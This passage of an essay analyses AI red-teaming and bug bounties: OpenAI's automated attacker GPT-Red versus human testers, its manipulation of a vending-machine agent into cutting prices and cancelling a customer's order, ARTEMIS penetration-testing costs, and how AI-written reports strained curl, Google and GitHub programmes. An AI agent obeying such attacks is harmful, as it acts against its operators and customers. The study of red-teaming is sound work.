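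That contact is difficult to offer to thousands of strangers, and retained testers usually give up some independence for it. OpenAI's third-party assessors need its approval to publish, so readers may learn only what the company agrees to release. A retained tester's published findings would be easier to trust if the contract fixed the grounds for refusing publication, such as protecting users or trade secrets, before the work began.

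## How automated attackers and AI-written reports change the work for people

Automated attackers can now find many of the failures that AI developers pay people to look for. In results OpenAI published in July 2026, its attack model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. AI tools have also made reports so easy to write that several well-known bug bounties stopped paying or restricted entry during 2026. Some of the work still seems to need people, but newcomers have a harder time getting their reports read.

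### GPT-Red against human testers

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of target models. The model, also called GPT-Red, earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the targets earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the targets improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for the equivalent stage of training its main products.

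To compare models with people, the researchers took scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. The unmodified GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks first, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the rates of 84% and 13%. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human testers, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

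The comparison has other limits. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, so the 13% doesn't show what the best participants could do. One person's reusable template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants also didn't know which of 13 models they were attacking, and the prize money came to about $75 for each combination of model and scenario. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models. A fairer test would be to pay the contest's leaders to attack GPT-5.1 alone, with the same feedback GPT-Red received.

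GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is one case, but it suggests the model's ability isn't limited to contest scenarios.

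OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%, and GPT-5.6 resisted all the old human attacks that the researchers reran. Neither result measures how well new human attacks would work against GPT-5.6. Rerunning old attacks can be badly misleading. In tests of other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

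### What automated testing costs

Costs are easier to compare in ordinary security work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tests professional network testers against an AI system called ARTEMIS. Over about 16 hours, one version of ARTEMIS cost $291 ($18 an hour) and another cost $944 ($59 an hour). The two found similar numbers of flaws, so the cheaper version cost less than a third as much per flaw.

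The average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. The cost figures for ARTEMIS cover the use of the underlying models but not building the system. ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best human participants investigated further. In one case it reported a flaw in a product but missed a more serious one in the same product.

GPT-Red probably has the opposite cost structure to a bounty. OpenAI paid for a very large training run before it had any findings, and each further attack should be cheap. Only a few companies can afford a training run that large, but many more could afford to run an unmodified model that can test its own attacks.

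Developers that use automated attackers before release may have to pay people more for each flaw they find afterwards. An expert who needs a $30,000 bounty to justify a search with a 5% chance of success would need $150,000 if an automated attacker had already removed enough flaws to cut that chance to 1%. If AI tools also halved the expert's search time, $75,000 would be enough.

### What is left for people

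The evidence that people are better than automated attackers at finding new kinds of attack is only suggestive. Wallace and colleagues raise the possibility without testing it, and the human successes in *The Attacker Moves Second* predate GPT-Red. Automated attackers can also find new kinds of attack, since GPT-Red came up with one that was new to its developers.

Relying on one automated attacker also risks limiting the variety of attacks. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow set of approaches. Training against many targets helped, and the researchers saw a wide variety when they inspected GPT-Red's attacks. But a developer that replaces 50 leading testers with one model still depends on a single source of ideas, however many attacks the model produces.

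There is better evidence for having people judge harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), software judged whether an automated attacker had succeeded. The researchers would have preferred human judges, but they were harder to arrange because deciding whether an unfamiliar kind of answer is harmful takes specialist expertise. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the automated grading recorded one success among the old human attacks, which human inspection showed was an error. These examples support paying experts to check results, but they don't show that experts are better at producing attacks.

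There is little evidence on how well automated attackers work in languages other than English. The attacker in the same 2026 paper was not specifically trained or tested in them. GPT-Red's training included several languages, so this limitation may be temporary. Knowledge of a particular culture or region could matter more than language, since a tester has to know that a remark is dangerous there before looking for it. This is a plausible reason to hire local testers, but their advantage has not been measured.

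People can also direct automated tools. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance, so a tester with a good idea could leave the repetitive attempts to the model. In Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Michael Skelton of the bounty platform Bugcrowd describes skilled researchers who find one fault in a company's access controls and then use AI to look for the same fault across the company's systems. Work that once took years can take hours or days. Neither account measures how much a skilled operator adds.

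Developers' spending suggests that they still want human testers. OpenAI doubled its top reward for biological jailbreaks in the month it announced GPT-Red, and it says it will continue human and third-party testing. Reflection helped fund Gray Swan's contest that autumn, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists improving future models and safeguards as one reason. Such contests may also be good publicity, so the spending is weak evidence of how much the human findings are worth.

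### The flood of reports

Bugcrowd reported in March 2026 that its queue had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Many of the reports had little evidence and followed the same template. The company blamed inexperienced people using AI, automated systems that submit in bulk, and security firms that appeared to be using its analysts' decisions as free labels to train their own AI.

Experienced testers also contributed to the rise in low-quality AI-written reports. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, told the Financial Times that AI agents sometimes misled these testers, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

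Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used open-source data transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 after almost seven years (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). He wanted to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. In one 16-hour period he had received seven reports, and none identified a security flaw.

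According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports had mostly stopped by April, but the total number of reports had risen. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 level. The table combines these accounts, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
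|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 400 to 500 |
| Share confirmed as security flaws | About 15% | Under 5% | 15% to 16% |
| Confirmed flaws | About 15 | Under 10 | 60 to 80 |
| Reports checked per confirmed flaw | About 7 | Over 20 | 6 to 7 |

In 2025, curl's maintainers had twice as much work but probably confirmed fewer flaws. Their workload rose sharply again in 2026, but the share of reports that led to confirmed flaws returned to its level before the 2025 surge. Ending the bounty may have discouraged bad reports, but it can't explain the rise in good ones, which probably came from better AI models. The project also switched reporting platforms twice in those months, so it is hard to isolate the effect of ending the bounty.

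Good reports can overwhelm a small team as well. The June 2026 release of curl fixed 18 security flaws, a record for the project, and the maintainers merged fewer new features than they had wanted. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions in late March. HackerOne said that flaws were being found faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments in April because of bad reports but still credits people for valid ones, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

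Larger companies have mostly restricted their programmes instead of closing them. Google's freeze in October applies only to its open-source bounty, which still accepts reports about the software supply chain. Google expects to announce a new format in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March, it had warned about AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

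In May, Google shifted bug bounty money towards flaws that are harder for AI to find, raising the top Android reward to $1.5 million and cutting Chrome payments (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*).

### What four times as many reports cost

Bounty programs received many invalid reports before AI. Sophos has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 reports it has received since opening its public bounty in December 2017, with an average reward of about $447. Brown and Jaycox found a similar rate for Google's first AI reports, about one in six of which led to a fix.

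Checking a report can cost more than the reward. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a report can take two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a month, 19 of them valid. Every report takes two hours to check, and an analyst's time costs $75 an hour. Submissions then rise fourfold, but the number of valid reports stays the same. In the last column, the programme adds an automated filter that closes 80% of the invalid reports and mistakenly closes 10% of the valid ones.

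| | Before | Four times the reports | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Reports that a person checks | 100 | 400 | 93 |
| Hours of checking | 200 | 800 | 186 |
| Valid findings confirmed | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Review cost per valid finding | $790 | $3,160 | $820 |

After the rise, the programme spends about seven times as much on review per valid finding as Sophos pays for an average one. If each report took eight hours to review, that cost would exceed $12,600. Cutting rewards would barely reduce this cost unless doing so also led to fewer bad reports.

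Many programmes can't hire more analysts at short notice. If this one kept to 200 hours a month and checked reports in random order, it would get through a quarter of them and confirm about five of the 19 valid findings. The people who sent the other reports would have to wait, and slow replies were the most common reason that bug hunters gave Akgul and colleagues for leaving a programme.

The filter brings the cost almost back to its original level but rejects two valid findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which findings it rejects. It may be more likely to mistake an unusual report from a newcomer for an error than a report of a familiar flaw from a regular contributor, so a developer should have people check a random sample of the rejected reports.

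Some invented reports will get through any filter. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a flaw that turned out to be fabricated.

### How entry limits affect newcomers

The quickest way to shorten the queue is to favour testers with a good record. In July, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) created a permanent invitation-only programme with faster replies and higher pay. At the same time, it cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A tester can qualify for the private programme with enough findings at any one severity.

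| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Findings needed to qualify | Pay lost while qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $20,000 or more |

The last column shows how much less a newcomer earns for the qualifying findings than a private tester would for the same work. In return, GitHub publishes how newcomers can join the private programme, which is fairer than relying on personal invitations. The private programme's higher pay should also help GitHub keep its best testers.

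Newcomers to GitHub's public programme can submit up to four reports before they need a good enough score on HackerOne. If each report has a 15% chance of being valid, the rate at curl, a newcomer has a 48% chance of at least one valid report in four. At 5%, the chance is 19%. Someone who tests each finding carefully will do much better, but many people learn to do that by having reports rejected.

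Bugcrowd has required proof of identity for its managed bounties since May. People complete the check only once, and it makes it harder for them to return under a new name after a ban. Those who haven't completed it can still use Bugcrowd's disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing. Bugcrowd also limits how many unresolved reports an account with a poor record can have at once. OpenAI is a Bugcrowd client, so these rules probably affect people who test its products.

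Limits on open reports can block valid findings. Apple caps open reports and can pause a tester's reports for 180 days after repeated unchecked AI submissions. The cap affected at least one report of a valid Mac flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. A cap is especially awkward for AI testing if a tester has to report the same weakness separately for each product it affects.

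Requiring a deposit that is returned only for valid reports could make bulk submission unprofitable. Suppose the deposit is $20 and a valid finding earns $447. A bulk submitter with a 1% success rate would expect about $4 in rewards per report and lose almost $20 in deposits. A newcomer with a 15% success rate would expect $67 in rewards and lose $17 in deposits on average, while an expert with a 60% success rate would lose $8. The deposit therefore costs newcomers more than experts, and having to pay it upfront could deter people with little money.

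Automated replay seems the fairest way to screen reports. Sophos suggests running the tester's demonstration on a clean copy of the product and confirming the result before a person reads the report. This tests the claim regardless of the tester's reputation. It still favours people who can build a working demonstration, though AI tools can help newcomers with that. For a language model, the developer would also need to repeat the attack many times and have someone judge any harmful answers.

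Tighter rules can also exclude whole kinds of AI failure. GitHub generally rejects reports of prompt injection when a user chose to give an AI tool the material containing the attack. GitHub argued in an earlier post that users are responsible for deciding whether to trust such material. This rule removes many reports from the queue, but it gives testers less reason to study a common way of using AI tools.

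### A wider pool or a narrower one

AI tools could widen the pool of testers by lowering the skill needed to find and describe a flaw. The clearest figures come from Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty for WordPress add-ons. Wordfence (2026) counted 321 active researchers in March 2026, 51% more than in February. Reports rose by 59%, so most of the growth came from extra people rather than more reports per person. Some people may have been counted more than once, because Bugcrowd found duplicate accounts on its own platform.

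Wordfence paid $62,174 that month for 318 valid findings, and the five highest earners received 43% of it. Even if everyone else had shared the rest equally, the effective number of earners would have been about 26 out of 321. One month of figures can't show whether AI made pay more concentrated, but much of the money can still go to a few people when the crowd is growing fast.

Most of curl's reports also come from people who have never reported to the project before, according to *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026). Many use pseudonyms, so the maintainers can't tell beginners from experts who are trying a new target. Even before the recent tools, about half of the people who reported flaws to Mozilla or Linux in a given year were doing so for the first time, so curl's large share of newcomers may not be new.

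The best-equipped testers may instead pull further ahead. GPT-Red succeeded more often when it had more computing power for each attack, which would favour people with large budgets. But the version of ARTEMIS that cost three times as much found about the same number of flaws. Skill could matter more than budget if experts are better at choosing targets and recognising false results. Gray Swan's chief executive already thinks fewer people can succeed against current agents.

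More people could submit reports while fewer earn a worthwhile amount. I think this is the most likely outcome for AI testing, although the evidence comes mainly from ordinary software. Google's records up to 2024 are a baseline from before the best tools spread. To measure the change, a developer would need each tester's share of valid findings before and after those tools spread, along with which tools they used and what they spent on computing.
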